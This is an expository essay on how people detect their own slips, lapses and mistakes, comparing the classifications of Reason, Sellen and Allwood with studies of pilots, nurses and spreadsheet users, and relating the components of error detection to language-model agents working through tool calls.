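# How people notice their own errors, and which of those ways AI agents have

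## What an error is and what noticing one requires

Human error is a subject of psychology and of human factors, the applied discipline that fits machines and procedures to the people who use them. Researchers have studied errors by pilots, nurses and control-room operators, and in everyday tasks such as making tea. At first they mostly asked where errors come from and how to prevent them. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a survey of the field, describes how interest later moved to what happens after an error, partly because prevention cannot eliminate errors. A person who has made an error can still limit the damage, but usually has to notice it first. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives the example of a word processor that keeps a backup copy of every file, which helps only if the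 user realises that the original is gone.

Language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, also make errors. Psychologists have asked how people's errors are discovered and whether people can find their own errors without help, and we can ask the same about these agents.

In the best-known definition, from the psychologist James Reason, an error is any occasion on which a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, repeats two examples of why the definition mentions chance. A pedestrian who is hit by falling space debris while crossing the street doesn't reach the other side, but has made no error. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green reaches the goal despite playing the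 shot badly.

Under this definition, an observer has to know what the person was trying to do, as well as what they did, to identify an error. The definition does not cover deliberate rule-breaking, which the literature calls violation. Alexander excluded violations from the thesis because people who break a rule on purpose need no help noticing that they have done so.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

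In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) sorts errors by asking whether the person meant to act and whether the actions went as planned. If the person did not mean to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the trouble probably lies in the plan, and the error is a mistake.

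Slips, lapses and mistakes occur at different stages between an idea and a finished action. A slip is a failure of execution, where the action departs from a correct intention, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. A lapse is a failure of storage, where the person forgets to carry out an intended step. People rarely act on an intention at once, so they have to hold it in memory until the right moment. A mistake is a failure of planning, where the action goes as intended but the plan or belief behind it is wrong. Reason's example is a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble, which is a mistake even if the arithmetic is correct.

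An invented office task shows all three. In May, the owner of a small firm asks the bookkeeper to archive last year's invoices and then email the accountant. The owner means the firm's last financial year, which ran from April to March.

- The bookkeeper mistypes the name of the archive folder, and the computer obligingly creates a new folder under the misspelt name and puts the invoices there. This is the slip.
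- The bookkeeper archives the invoices, takes a phone call, and never sends the email. This is the lapse.
- The bookkeeper takes "last year" to mean January to December, and archives exactly those months. This is the mistake. The archive now holds three months that do not belong in it and lacks three that do.

The bookkeeper did what they set out to do, so the mistake is an error only when measured against the owner's goal. Blavier and colleagues mention an older definition of error as deviation from a norm, and add that the norm may be internal or external to the person. For anyone who works on someone else's instructions, including every AI agent, the external norm is often the one that matters.

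Reason later tied these kinds of error to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, where people run through practised routines with little conscious control. Mistakes occur at the other two levels. At the rule-based level, people recognise a familiar problem and apply a ready-made solution. At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready-made solution and must work one out. A bookkeeper who has always worked for firms that close their books in December, and follows that habit here, has misapplied a normally good rule. A newcomer who makes the same wrong archive because they have never heard of a financial year has made a knowledge-based mistake.

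The borders between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, describes an experimental text editor in which a user might try to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program was waiting for a command. The program then destroyed the manuscript, followed by the means of recovering it. Norman counts this as a slip caused by misjudging the program's state. Yet Alexander describes rule-based mistakes in much the same terms, as misclassifying a situation and then applying a rule that would have suited a different one. Omissions are also hard to classify. Alexander treats them as equivalent to lapses, but Reason points out that a step can be left out at any stage, including planning. If the bookkeeper never understood that the email was part of the job, it was left out because of a mistake. Any count of how often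 people catch each kind of error therefore depends partly on where the researcher drew these lines.

### Detection, identification and recovery

"Catching" an error can mean several things. Detection is realising that an error has occurred, whether or not one knows what it is. Identification is working out what went wrong. Recovery is undoing the error or containing its effects. Blavier and colleagues credit the psychologist Abigail Sellen, writing partly with Norman, with adding identification as a separate step between the other two.

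People can detect an error without identifying it. In one of Norman's cases, two people had agreed to use an expensive pair of scissors only for cutting hair. One saw the other trimming loose threads with them and protested, "That's a hair comb." The other apologised and fetched another pair. A minute or two later, the speaker noticed the wrong word and corrected it. The listener then admitted to having had a vague feeling that something was wrong, without being sure what.

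Identifying an error does not always lead to recovery either, because it may be too late. *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective* (Jambon, 1998) gives the example of an aircrew that forgets to extend the landing gear. For a few minutes, the crew can simply extend it. Once the aircraft is too low, they have to abandon the approach and go round again, which uses time and fuel. After the aircraft has touched down on its belly, they know exactly what the error was but can no longer correct it.

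People can also recover from an error without identifying it. Someone who presses "undo" when a document suddenly looks wrong may recover completely without learning which key caused the problem. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, say that the source of a breakdown is sometimes irrelevant, and that getting round the problem directly can be the best way to resume work.

Jambon distinguishes backward recovery, which restores the state before the error, from forward recovery, which moves from the erroneous state to the one the person wanted. The bookkeeper who finds the invoices in the misspelt folder can recover backward by moving them back and starting again, or forward by renaming the folder. Only forward recovery makes sense for the forgotten email, which means sending it late. Backward recovery is impossible for an email that has gone out with wrong information,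 because a correction does not unsend it. This is one reason it matters when a person notices an error, as well as whether they notice it.

### What a detection needs

People catch many slips just after starting them. For example, someone starts to pour tea into an open tin next to the cup, then stops. Norman infers from such cases that something must be monitoring behaviour, and that it must be separate from whatever selects and carries out the action.

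Alexander breaks noticing an error into three components: feedback about the action or its outcome, a reference value to compare the feedback with, and a monitoring system that makes the comparison. For the mistyped folder, the feedback is the name on the screen, the reference is the name the bookkeeper had in mind, and the comparison happens if the bookkeeper looks up and reads. If any one of these is absent, the slip goes unnoticed. The screen may not display the name, or the bookkeeper may have forgotten the intended name, or may already be thinking about the accountant.

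The feedback can come from different sources. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) groups the ways people noticed nearly 600 everyday errors into action-based detection, outcome-based detection, and detection through limiting functions, which are constraints in the surroundings that block a wrong action.

Having all three components is not enough, because feedback and reference must also be of the same kind. Norman gives the example of a driver who intends to go home and, on the way, moves the right hand down and the left hand up. Nobody can tell whether these movements are right by comparing them with the intention "drive home", because the intention is far too abstract. Norman therefore supposes that many comparisons run at many levels, each checking one layer of the action against the layer of the plan that specified it.

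This arrangement can miss errors, as in a case Norman records. A van driver wanted the passenger to adjust the wing mirror but said "window" instead. The passenger asked what to do with the window, the driver repeated the request, and they had the same exchange several times. In Norman's reading, the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, which it did, but not whether it was the right word to choose.

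Lapses are hard to notice for a different reason. An action that never happened produces no result to inspect, so a person is unlikely to be watching for one. If the person has also forgotten the intention, they have neither feedback nor a reference to compare it with. Norman remarks that in this case there is little to signal the error to the person or to an onlooker. The bookkeeper who forgot to send the email sees a tidy archive and an empty to-do list, just as they would if they had sent it.

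With a mistake, feedback and reference are both present, and they agree. The bookkeeper intended to archive January to December, looks in the folder, and finds January to December. However carefully the bookkeeper compares the action with the intention, the two match, because the error is in the intention. Norman states that this system cannot register the error if a person has specified the intention wrongly.

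Reason, quoted by Darby, adds that it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been. A mistake can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and people may still dispute whether it was a mistake after someone points it out. For example, the owner and the bookkeeper could disagree about what "last year" means in May.

People do discover their own mistakes, though, so an account that rules this out would be wrong. Rizzo and colleagues object to the assumption that the reference is fixed before the action and doesn't change. They argue that only some of what a person knows is active at any time, and that incoming information can itself call up the knowledge by which the person then judges it. Suppose the bookkeeper, while moving files, sees a March invoice with the note "last of the financial year". The bookkeeper wasn't expecting the note, but it brings to mind a fact they already knew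 and had not used, and the archive now looks wrong. Rizzo and colleagues present this model as a basis for advice to software designers and do not test it in that article, though they cite experimental work in support of the idea. The model adds something the simpler account leaves out, which is that noticing a mistake depends on the right reminder turning up. Mistakes are hard to notice, on this view, because a person may have the relevant knowledge without it ever becoming active.

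### What a language-model agent is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can explain how to archive invoices but cannot move the files. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's input, processes its output, runs external tools and tracks the state of the task. A tool is anything the harness can operate at the model's request, such as a command that lists a folder's contents or sends an email.

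Suppose the owner gives the invoice job to an agent. The harness assembles a context, which is everything the model has before it when it produces its next output. At first, the context contains the owner's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model typically begins with written reasoning, for instance that "last year" means January to December and that it should first check which files exist. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the resulting list of files to the context, and calls the model again. The model then produces the commands that move the files, and the harness returns any output, which may be an error message or nothing at all. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing continues without human involvement until the model writes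 that the task is finished or the harness stops it. The record of the whole run is called the trajectory.

A record of an agent's reasoning and tool calls can show all of the bookkeeper's errors. The reasoning may name one folder and the tool call another. The model may declare the task finished without having sent the email. Or it may plan to archive the calendar year and do so correctly, though the plan itself was wrong. Whether an agent has intentions in the sense that Reason's definitions assume is a separate question, but an observer can at least compare its written reasoning with what it did.

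The components of detection have rough counterparts in an AI agent. Feedback is what the tools return, which is the agent's only source of information about the state of the files. The reference is the owner's request and any plan the model has written down, for as long as the harness keeps both in the context. The comparison is harder to place. Norman supposed a monitor separate from the mechanism that selects and carries out the act, but the basic agent loop has no such part, whatever may happen inside the model. Unless whoever built the harness has added another check, the model that produced the wrong folder name also has to notice that it is wrong.

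## How Allwood, Sellen and Reason classify the ways people notice errors

Later studies of how people notice errors mostly borrow from three classifications. The Swedish psychologist Carl Martin Allwood classified what people did while reviewing their own calculations. Abigail Sellen classified the information that revealed everyday errors. James Reason classified errors by whether the person who made them, the surroundings or somebody else revealed them. Because each classification is based on something different, the same event can fall into classes with seemingly unrelated names, and classes with similar names can cover different events.

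### Allwood: what people do when they review their work

Allwood's evidence consists of think-aloud protocols, records of people saying what they are thinking while they solve a problem. In an early study, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked ten people to think aloud while solving two statistical problems, and instructed ten to check each step once they had finished it. The participants found 25 of their 56 errors. Most often they noticed that a calculation had produced an extreme value. They discovered some errors spontaneously, and others because they disliked something about the solution besides the number it gave. They found errors by working through a solution again only when the researchers had told them to check.

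The follow-up was *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (Allwood, 1984). Alexander reports that its sixteen participants noticed 69% of their errors. Lopez (2016), in *Error Detection and Recovery in Software Development*, explains that Allwood divided problem solving into a progressive phase, in which people work toward the goal, and an evaluative phase, in which they look back at what they have done. Allwood's categories describe episodes in the evaluative phase.

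Blavier and colleagues list four such categories. Suppose a student is working out the average height of ten classmates and how much their heights vary.

In an affirmative evaluation, the student judges the result by what they know about the likely answer. For example, they get an average of 171 cm, which seems about right, so they carry on.

A standard check is one the student makes without suspecting an error. For example, a student who always adds up a column twice might get a different total the second time.

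In direct error hypothesis formation, the student suddenly realises, or thinks they realise, what went wrong. For example, a student gets an average of 1,710 cm and immediately says they forgot to divide by ten.

In error suspicion, the student notices that a result is wrong but doesn't know why. For example, the typical distance from the average comes out at 90 cm, which cannot be right for a school class, so the student has to look for the mistake.

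Affirmative evaluation probably doesn't belong on a list of ways to detect errors, because it is a review that finds no error, whether or not there is one. Suppose the student who approved the average of 171 cm had written 150 for a classmate who is 180 cm tall. The true average would be 174 cm, and the student would have missed the error. Blavier and colleagues include affirmative evaluation, but Lopez counts only the other three, describing them as negative evaluations, in which a person is dissatisfied with earlier work. Alexander also lists only three.

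Roughly, someone with a direct error hypothesis detects an error and identifies it at the same time, while someone with an error suspicion only detects it. Despite the word "direct", the realisation may come later in the work, as Alexander points out, and it may follow from seeing a result. Blavier and colleagues describe someone reacting to a strange result and going straight to an explanation.

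Alexander's thesis also seems to contain a slip. Alexander writes that Allwood argued for two basic types of detection, one sudden and direct and the other more elaborate, and that the sudden type corresponds to the standard check. The sudden type is almost certainly the direct error hypothesis, because a few paragraphs earlier Alexander uses the word "suddenly" to define that hypothesis and describes the standard check as something people begin without having seen anything odd.

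### Sellen: what information gives the error away

Sellen used diaries to study errors in everyday life, most of which lacks the right answers and written steps of statistical problems. Alexander reports that seventy-five people recorded the errors they made throughout the day and how they noticed them. *Detection of Everyday Errors* describes the resulting collection as ranging from small errors of movement to forgotten intentions and errors of judgement. Sellen began sorting the reports by what kind of information people used to detect each error and what they compared it with.

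In action-based detection, people notice an error from the action itself, before they have seen any result. Alexander reports that 11.2% of the errors were detected this way. Blavier and colleagues describe two forms. In the first, the movement doesn't match the planned one, so a typist can know that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. In the second, each movement fits the action under way but conflicts with an intention the person has stopped attending to. For example, someone who wants coffee starts making tea, and notices when their attention returns to what they wanted. An onlooker usually can't help, because they see only someone making tea correctly.

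Outcome-based detection accounted for 39.5%, the largest share. Usually, the person expects one result and gets another, as when someone presses a switch for the hall light and the kitchen light comes on. Sellen also describes people who look for an error they know they tend to make. In January, for example, many people check a date after writing it because they know they might have written last year's. They notice the error because the result matches a familiar pattern of error, rather than because it differs from the result they expected.

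Limiting functions accounted for 7.6%. The standard example is a key that won't open the door. Lopez mentions a subtler case from Sellen, in which someone tries to unzip trousers that fasten with buttons and fails because there is no zip to pull, although nothing blocks their hand.

In another 15.6% of cases, another person had to step in.

The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. People noticed these when something reminded them of what they had intended to do. The reminder could be something in their surroundings or thoughts, a goal that was still unmet, or a review of what they had done. Sellen judged this to be a fundamentally different process from noticing a slip, because a slip involves an action that the person can examine.

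These percentages, which Alexander took from Sellen's 1990 account of the study, add up to 100.1%. Rounding would explain the extra 0.1, so Sellen apparently put each error in only one class. If we leave out the lapses, outcome-based detection accounts for about 53% of the rest, detection by another person about 21%, action-based detection about 15% and limiting functions about 10%.

A diary contains only errors that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. People most often noticed these everyday errors from the results (39.5%), but the figures cannot give a detection rate for any route because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. They probably also understate action-based detection, since few people who correct a keystroke within half a second will stop to write about it, whereas they may well remember being locked out.

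### Reason: who or what brings the error to light

Reason's early studies, like Sellen's, relied on diaries, and Lopez notes that Reason asked people to record what they had intended to do. *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his book *Human Error* (1990), starts from the point that nobody can guarantee that errors will be eliminated, and that some technologies make ordinary human fallibility a serious danger. According to Blavier and colleagues, Reason describes three ways an error can be detected: through the person's own monitoring, through something in the environment, or by another person.

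Sources describe self-monitoring, the first term in this classification, in different ways. Blavier and colleagues treat it as a largely automatic process that filters actions as they happen, and they equate it with Sellen's action-based detection. Saward's thesis on aircraft maintenance in the Royal Navy takes the same three routes from a 1994 article by Dieter Zapf and Reason, but describes the monitoring as conscious. Johnson's *GEMS*, a lecture outline on Reason's model of error, lists under self-monitoring correcting posture and movements, and detecting speech errors, action slips and errors in problem solving.

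Johnson's list is hard to fit into either narrow reading, because people correct their balance on a moving bus without thinking but have to think to find the flaw in a calculation. On the broad reading, self-monitoring covers everything people find out about their own errors without help. Donald Norman had used the same term more narrowly. Rizzo and colleagues report that in 1984 he distinguished self-monitoring, in which a person compares the action with what they expected to do, from noticing an error because it has done harm. Norman's two ways are close to Sellen's action-based and outcome-based detection. Reason's self-monitoring, read broadly, could include both.

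Reason's environmental route is also wider than Sellen's limiting functions. Lopez describes two parts of it, the forcing function and cued discovery. A forcing function blocks the action, so it corresponds to a limiting function. In cued discovery, something in the surroundings gives a person the chance to return to the right approach. Reason's example is a person changing a tyre who goes from one difficulty to the next with too narrow a view of the problem. A cue may help that person notice the error without blocking any action.

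### Where the classifications disagree

The table below places nine events in each scheme. Several placements are matters of interpretation.

| Event | Allwood | Sellen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typist feels a finger hit the wrong key | Direct error hypothesis | Action-based | Self-monitoring |
| A student gets an average of 1,710 cm and realises at once that they forgot to divide | Direct error hypothesis | Outcome-based | Self-monitoring or environment |
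| A student gets a strange result and cannot explain it | Error suspicion | Outcome-based | Self-monitoring or environment |
| A student repeats a sum as a matter of habit and gets another total | Standard check | Outcome-based | Self-monitoring or environment |
| Someone checks a date in January and finds last year's | Standard check | Outcome-based, by matching a familiar error | Self-monitoring or environment |
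| A key will not open a door | No separate category | Limiting function | Environment, as a forcing function |
| A colleague points out a wrong figure | Outside the scheme | Another person | Another person |
| A person at rest suddenly remembers a step they left out | Direct error hypothesis, at a stretch | Lapse, set apart | Self-monitoring, if it need not be deliberate |
| A student approves a plausible but wrong answer | Affirmative evaluation | Not detected | Not detected |

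The most common event in Sellen's diaries, seeing for oneself that a result is wrong, has no clear place in Reason's scheme. For example, a bookkeeper opens the archive folder and finds it empty because the invoices went into a misspelt one. In Sellen's scheme, this is outcome-based detection. On the broad reading of Reason, it is self-monitoring, because the bookkeeper found the error alone. But Blavier and colleagues match Reason's environmental route with external feedback, which would include the empty folder on the screen. Lopez avoids the problem by summarising Reason as saying that people detect errors during the action, from outcomes or from environmental cues. This gives outcomes their own category, but it makes Reason's scheme so similar to Sellen's that little of the original division remains.

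Sellen's scheme also has an uncertain border, between action-based and outcome-based detection. Blavier and colleagues count noticing a mismatch between a conscious intention and an action, such as making tea instead of coffee, as action-based detection, while Lopez counts it as outcome-based. Blavier and colleagues seem closer to Sellen's definition, and Alexander also says that action-based detection can involve comparison with higher-level goals and intentions. But making tea takes several minutes, so the classification can depend on when the person notices the error. A person who stops with a hand on the tea caddy has noticed the action, while one who stops at the sight of a full teapot has noticed a result. Between those points, the classification depends on where we say one action ends and the next begins.

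Allwood's categories do not match Sellen's either, although Alexander equates the direct error hypothesis with action-based detection and error suspicion with outcome-based detection. The student with the average of 1,710 cm is a counterexample, because they form a direct error hypothesis but notice the error only from the result. Allwood classifies detections by how much people understand when they become dissatisfied, and Sellen by what they were looking at. People who notice an error in the action may well usually know what the error is, but we can test this only if we define the two separately.

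Lopez connects the standard check with Sellen's cases of people on the lookout for familiar errors, such as getting the date wrong in January. The connection is reasonable, because the person checks the date without any particular reason to think it is wrong. What they then see is still an outcome. The same event can therefore be both a standard check, which describes why the person looked, and outcome-based detection, which describes the information they found.

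"Another person" describes who noticed an error, not how they noticed it. Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, which concerns air traffic control, treats who detected an error, when and how as separate questions. A colleague who catches the bookkeeper's error might do so by watching the typing, opening the folder or making a weekly check. *Detection of Everyday Errors* lists only three broad categories of ways people realise their own errors, and none of them is another person. Alexander adds another person as a fourth category, as do Blavier and colleagues.

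Some detections fit none of the schemes well. Saward describes an engineer who tops up an aircraft's engine oil, forgets to replace the filler cap, and remembers it later while resting in the crew room or doing other work. No one had told the engineer about the cap, nor was the engineer deliberately reviewing the job. Saward therefore separates such cases from the three routes in Zapf and Reason and treats them as a kind of monitoring that is neither planned nor conscious. Sellen's separate treatment of lapses does allow for the event, since one thought can remind a person of another.

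### The division used from here on

From here on, "detection route" means action-based detection, outcome-based detection, limiting functions, routine checks or another person. The list is based mainly on Sellen's classification. "Routine checks" is a plainer name for Allwood's standard checks.

The main reason to follow Sellen is that we can look for and change the information people use to notice errors. People have to see an error's result to notice the error that way. If they notice it from the action instead, a clearer display of the result can't explain how they noticed it, because the display comes too late. Reason's classification loses this difference wherever it counts both as self-monitoring.

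The same consideration counts against relying on Allwood's categories for language-model agents. Labelling a remark such as "wait, that's wrong" in an agent's written reasoning as a direct hypothesis or a suspicion wouldn't show whether the model produced it after a wrong folder name in its own tool call or after an error message from the tool. Someone trying to improve the agent would want to know this, and the trajectory shows which of the two was in the context at the time.

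Routine checks need their own category because the other ways of noticing errors depend on something happening, and a forgotten email leaves nothing to notice. Someone who goes through a list before finishing may still find the omission. Detection by other people also needs its own category because a colleague can understand the task differently, which matters most when the error is in the plan of the person who made it.

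Some events fit two of these routes because the routes are defined by different criteria, so we need an order of priority. If someone else pointed out the error, it counts as caught by another person, whatever that person saw. If people found their own error during a check they had no particular reason to make, it counts as caught by a routine check. Otherwise, the route depends on whether the person first noticed the action, its result or an obstacle. Spontaneous remembering, as with the filler cap, is outside this order and belongs with forgotten steps.

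This rule reclassifies a few of Sellen's cases. For example, she counted the date in January as outcome-based, but here it is a routine check. Her 39.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of her diary errors that would count as outcome-based here, and we can't tell from the published percentages how much lower the true share is.

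## Whether people catch slips more often than mistakes

James Reason thought that people catch slips more often than mistakes. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he calls mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips and lapses because they are subtler and more complex. The account of detection given earlier also suggests this, since a slip conflicts with what the person intended and a mistake does not.

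To test whether people catch slips more often than mistakes, we need a detection rate for each kind of error, which is the number of errors people noticed divided by the number they made. People can report the errors they noticed, but counting all their errors requires an observer who follows the whole task and knows what the right actions would have been. Few studies have had such an observer, and most of those that did took place in laboratories.

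### Studies that counted every error

In Allwood's 1984 study of statistical problem solving, according to Alexander, people noticed 87% of their execution errors but only 52% of their solution-method errors. Alexander treats execution errors, such as pressing the wrong key on a calculator, as slips, and solution-method errors, such as choosing an unsuitable formula, as rule-based mistakes.

These two groups made up 62% and 21% of the errors. The rest were skipped steps (9%), higher-level mathematical errors (5%) and a few others (2%). Alexander gives no detection rates for the rest, but we can estimate a combined rate from the overall rate of 69%, assuming that the shares refer to all errors made. Out of every 100 errors, people noticed about 54 of the 62 execution errors and 11 of the 21 solution-method errors, or 65 in total. That leaves about four noticed among the remaining sixteen or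 so, roughly a quarter. More than half of these remaining errors were skipped steps.

So we probably shouldn't assume that people catch lapses as often as slips. Reason averaged Allwood's results with those of two similar studies and found that people noticed 86.1% of their skill-based errors, which include both slips and lapses. Alexander objects that we can't tell from the average whether people notice the two equally often, and the skipped steps in Allwood's study suggest that they don't.

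The earlier experiment by Allwood and Montgomery, in which people found 25 of their 56 errors, helps less with this question. About half of the errors they found were computational, but without knowing how many of all 56 were computational, we can't tell how good people were at noticing such errors. The overall detection rate was 45%, far below the 69% of the follow-up, although both studies used statistical problems. Detection rates evidently depend a good deal on the particular problems and people.

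In 1987, Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola published a larger study, which Alexander also describes. Sixteen people solved problems with a computer database while thinking aloud. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one condition, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions, but people used the same database operations throughout and could learn to do them automatically. In the other, they looked for a different item in each of the four sessions, always in the same record. The table shows how people noticed each kind of error, in Allwood's categories, and how many they missed.

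| Condition and kind of error | Direct error hypothesis | Error suspicion | Standard check | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| First: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| First: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Second: slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Second: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Second: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

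The second condition supports Reason's claim, at least for knowledge-based mistakes. The figures for slips and lapses there add up to only 96%, so people may have missed up to 9% of them. Even then, they missed knowledge-based mistakes more than three times as often. In the first condition, there was almost no difference.

The difference disappears because people missed more slips and lapses in the first condition than in the second, and fewer knowledge-based mistakes. Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola's explanation for missed slips is that someone who is still working out what to do puts most of their attention into the plan and has little left for checking whether each small action matches it. This would fit the first condition, in which the complexity of the task kept changing, whereas people in the second returned to the same record each time and could spare more attention for their typing.

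The lower number of missed knowledge-based mistakes is harder to explain. People in the first condition became suspicious of an odd result more often (57% against 37%) and found more errors in standard checks (10% against 2%). The changing task may have made them warier, or their wrong plans may have happened to produce stranger results. The percentages are consistent with either explanation. They come from only sixteen people, who made about 80 errors each on average, so one unusually careful or careless participant could have shifted the figures for the less common errors.

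Even in the first condition, people who noticed a slip usually knew at once what the error was, but with most knowledge-based mistakes they knew only that something was wrong. Equal detection rates therefore do not mean that people correct the two kinds of error equally often.

Both Allwood's study and the database study may also exaggerate the gap because of how researchers sort errors. If someone presses a key and says "oops, wrong one", the researcher knows they meant to press another. If the person says nothing, the researcher may conclude that they meant to press that key. Researchers would then tend to classify noticed errors as slips and unnoticed ones as mistakes. Thinking aloud reduces this risk because people often say what they intend before they act, but they leave some intentions unspoken.

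A laboratory session also ends after an hour or two. If a student realises the next morning that the formula was wrong, the study has already counted the mistake as missed. Few people will later remember a mistyped digit. Short sessions therefore probably make mistakes look harder to catch than they are, though in many jobs a mistake caught the next morning has already caused damage.

Research on spreadsheets shows the widest gap. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) puts the detection rate at 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. The rate is 40% to 60% for errors in a formula and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as misunderstanding what the spreadsheet is supposed to calculate.

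Panko calls these numbers rough, and they combine studies of people building spreadsheets with studies of people testing them. The categories also differ from Reason's. A formula error can be the right calculation expressed badly, which may be a slip, and Panko counts leaving something out as a modelling error, although it may be a lapse. Still, many errors would have to be misclassified to turn a rate near zero into one near 90%.

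### Why diaries cannot settle the question

Sellen's diaries covered a much wider range of activities than these experiments, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. Reason remarks in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that many errors escape both the person who makes them and everyone nearby. A diary therefore can't be used to calculate the proportion of errors that people catch, because the total number of errors is unknown.

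An error diary alone can't show whether people catch slips more often than mistakes, because it leaves out the errors they didn't notice. Suppose a bookkeeper keeps one for a month and records 40 slips and 10 mistakes. If an auditor checks the whole month's work and finds that the bookkeeper actually made 50 slips and 40 mistakes, then the bookkeeper noticed 80% of the slips and 25% of the mistakes, as Reason would expect. But if the auditor finds 200 slips and 12 mistakes, then the bookkeeper noticed 20% of the slips and 83% of the mistakes.

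The same problem affects figures for how people notice errors. If the bookkeeper noticed 30 of the 50 recorded errors from their results, then results accounted for 60% of the detections in the diary. But seeing the result revealed a third of all the errors in the first case, where the bookkeeper made 90, and 14% in the second, where the bookkeeper made 212. Sellen's 39.5% for outcome-based detection is also a share of detections, so it would stay the same however many errors people had overlooked.

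People can overlook a very large number of their own errors. In a hospital study that Barker published in 1962, a trained observer watched nine nurses give medicines. Alexander reports that the observer recorded 93 errors, including eight by one nurse, and that the nurses noticed none of them. Of these errors, 37% were doses that the patient never got, 21% were doses that were too large or too small, 18% were drugs that nobody had ordered, 10% were extra doses, 10% were doses given at the wrong time, and 4% were the wrong form of the medicine.

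The investigators estimated that nurses would make about 51,000 such errors in a year, for which there were 36 incident reports, or one for roughly every 1,400 errors. If these nurses had kept diaries, the pages for the observed shifts would have been blank, and a researcher relying only on the diaries might have concluded that the nurses made no errors.

The nurses had little chance of noticing an error. They updated patients' records from medication cards and did not compare the cards with the physician's original orders again. If a patient then did badly, people attributed it to the illness or to a reaction to the medicine rather than to an error.

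Barker's zero is best read as a detection rate for errors that reached the patient, rather than for all the errors the nurses made, because the categories describe what the patient received or failed to receive. A nurse who picked up the wrong bottle, read the label and put it back had made a slip and caught it, but would presumably not appear in the count.

The categories also don't separate slips from mistakes. A nurse who gives twice the ordered dose may have misread the measure or correctly followed a card that was wrong. But the 93 errors probably include some slips or lapses, particularly since so many were missed doses. People can evidently fail to notice slips and lapses when nothing in their work draws attention to them.

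### Incident reports leave out the errors people caught early

Diaries miss errors that nobody noticed, and incident reports miss those that somebody noticed straight away. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) repeat Jens Rasmussen's observation that the frequencies of "human error" in such reports include only the errors people didn't catch and correct in time.

Alexander's own study used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary American scheme in which pilots and others describe incidents that were, or could have been, unsafe. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty for it. Alexander looked at 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights and kept 245. The excluded reports included deliberate violations and the many that did not explain how the error was discovered. Two researchers classified each report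 separately and then discussed any disagreements.

One captain understood a clearance to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000, which Alexander classed as a slip. Another captain was waiting for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to land, not realising that they don't come if the aircraft is descending too fast. The aircraft landed very hard, and Alexander classed the error as a mistake. The reports contained 49 slips, 101 lapses, 94 mistakes and one unclassified error. For most of these errors, Alexander could also tell who noticed them.

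| Who noticed | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made the error | 6 (14%) | 22 (26%) | 17 (19%) |
| Another crew member | 11 (26%) | 14 (16%) | 20 (22%) |
| Air traffic control | 26 (60%) | 44 (52%) | 50 (56%) |
| Other ground staff | 0 (0%) | 5 (6%) | 3 (3%) |

Among the errors that ended up in reports, pilots noticed a smaller share of their slips than of their mistakes, though the differences between the columns are not statistically significant. This doesn't show that Reason was wrong, because these shares aren't detection rates. They leave out errors that pilots caught and had no reason to report, such as typing 3,000, seeing it and changing it to 8,000.

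This could hide a large difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots make 1,000 slips and 100 mistakes, and immediately correct 950 of the slips and 50 of the mistakes. The remaining 50 of each develop into incidents. If controllers notice 30 of each, and the pilots and their colleagues notice the other 20, a table of the reports will show no difference between slips and mistakes, even though the pilots immediately caught 95% of their slips and only half of their mistakes.

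Alexander gives the same reason for the small number of slips in the reports, saying that pilots had probably corrected the others before anything happened. This is plausible and agrees with the laboratory studies, but the reports would also contain few slips if pilots seldom made them. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, which examines 99 errors by 72 mechanics, proposes that the number of skill-based errors in accident and incident records depends largely on how many opportunities the workplace offers for them. Alexander also reports that mistakes were the most common kind of error in US Navy and Marine Corps accidents. They may be common there because people miss them, because people make a lot of them, or because they do more harm.

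For similar reasons, the table doesn't support everything Alexander concludes from it in the abstract. Alexander writes there that lapses and mistakes are harder for pilots to notice, and that most of them required air traffic control to step in. But controllers also noticed most of the slips. Alexander accepts elsewhere in the thesis that the controllers' large share reflects why people file reports, since pilots have the most to gain from immunity when a controller has seen them break a rule.

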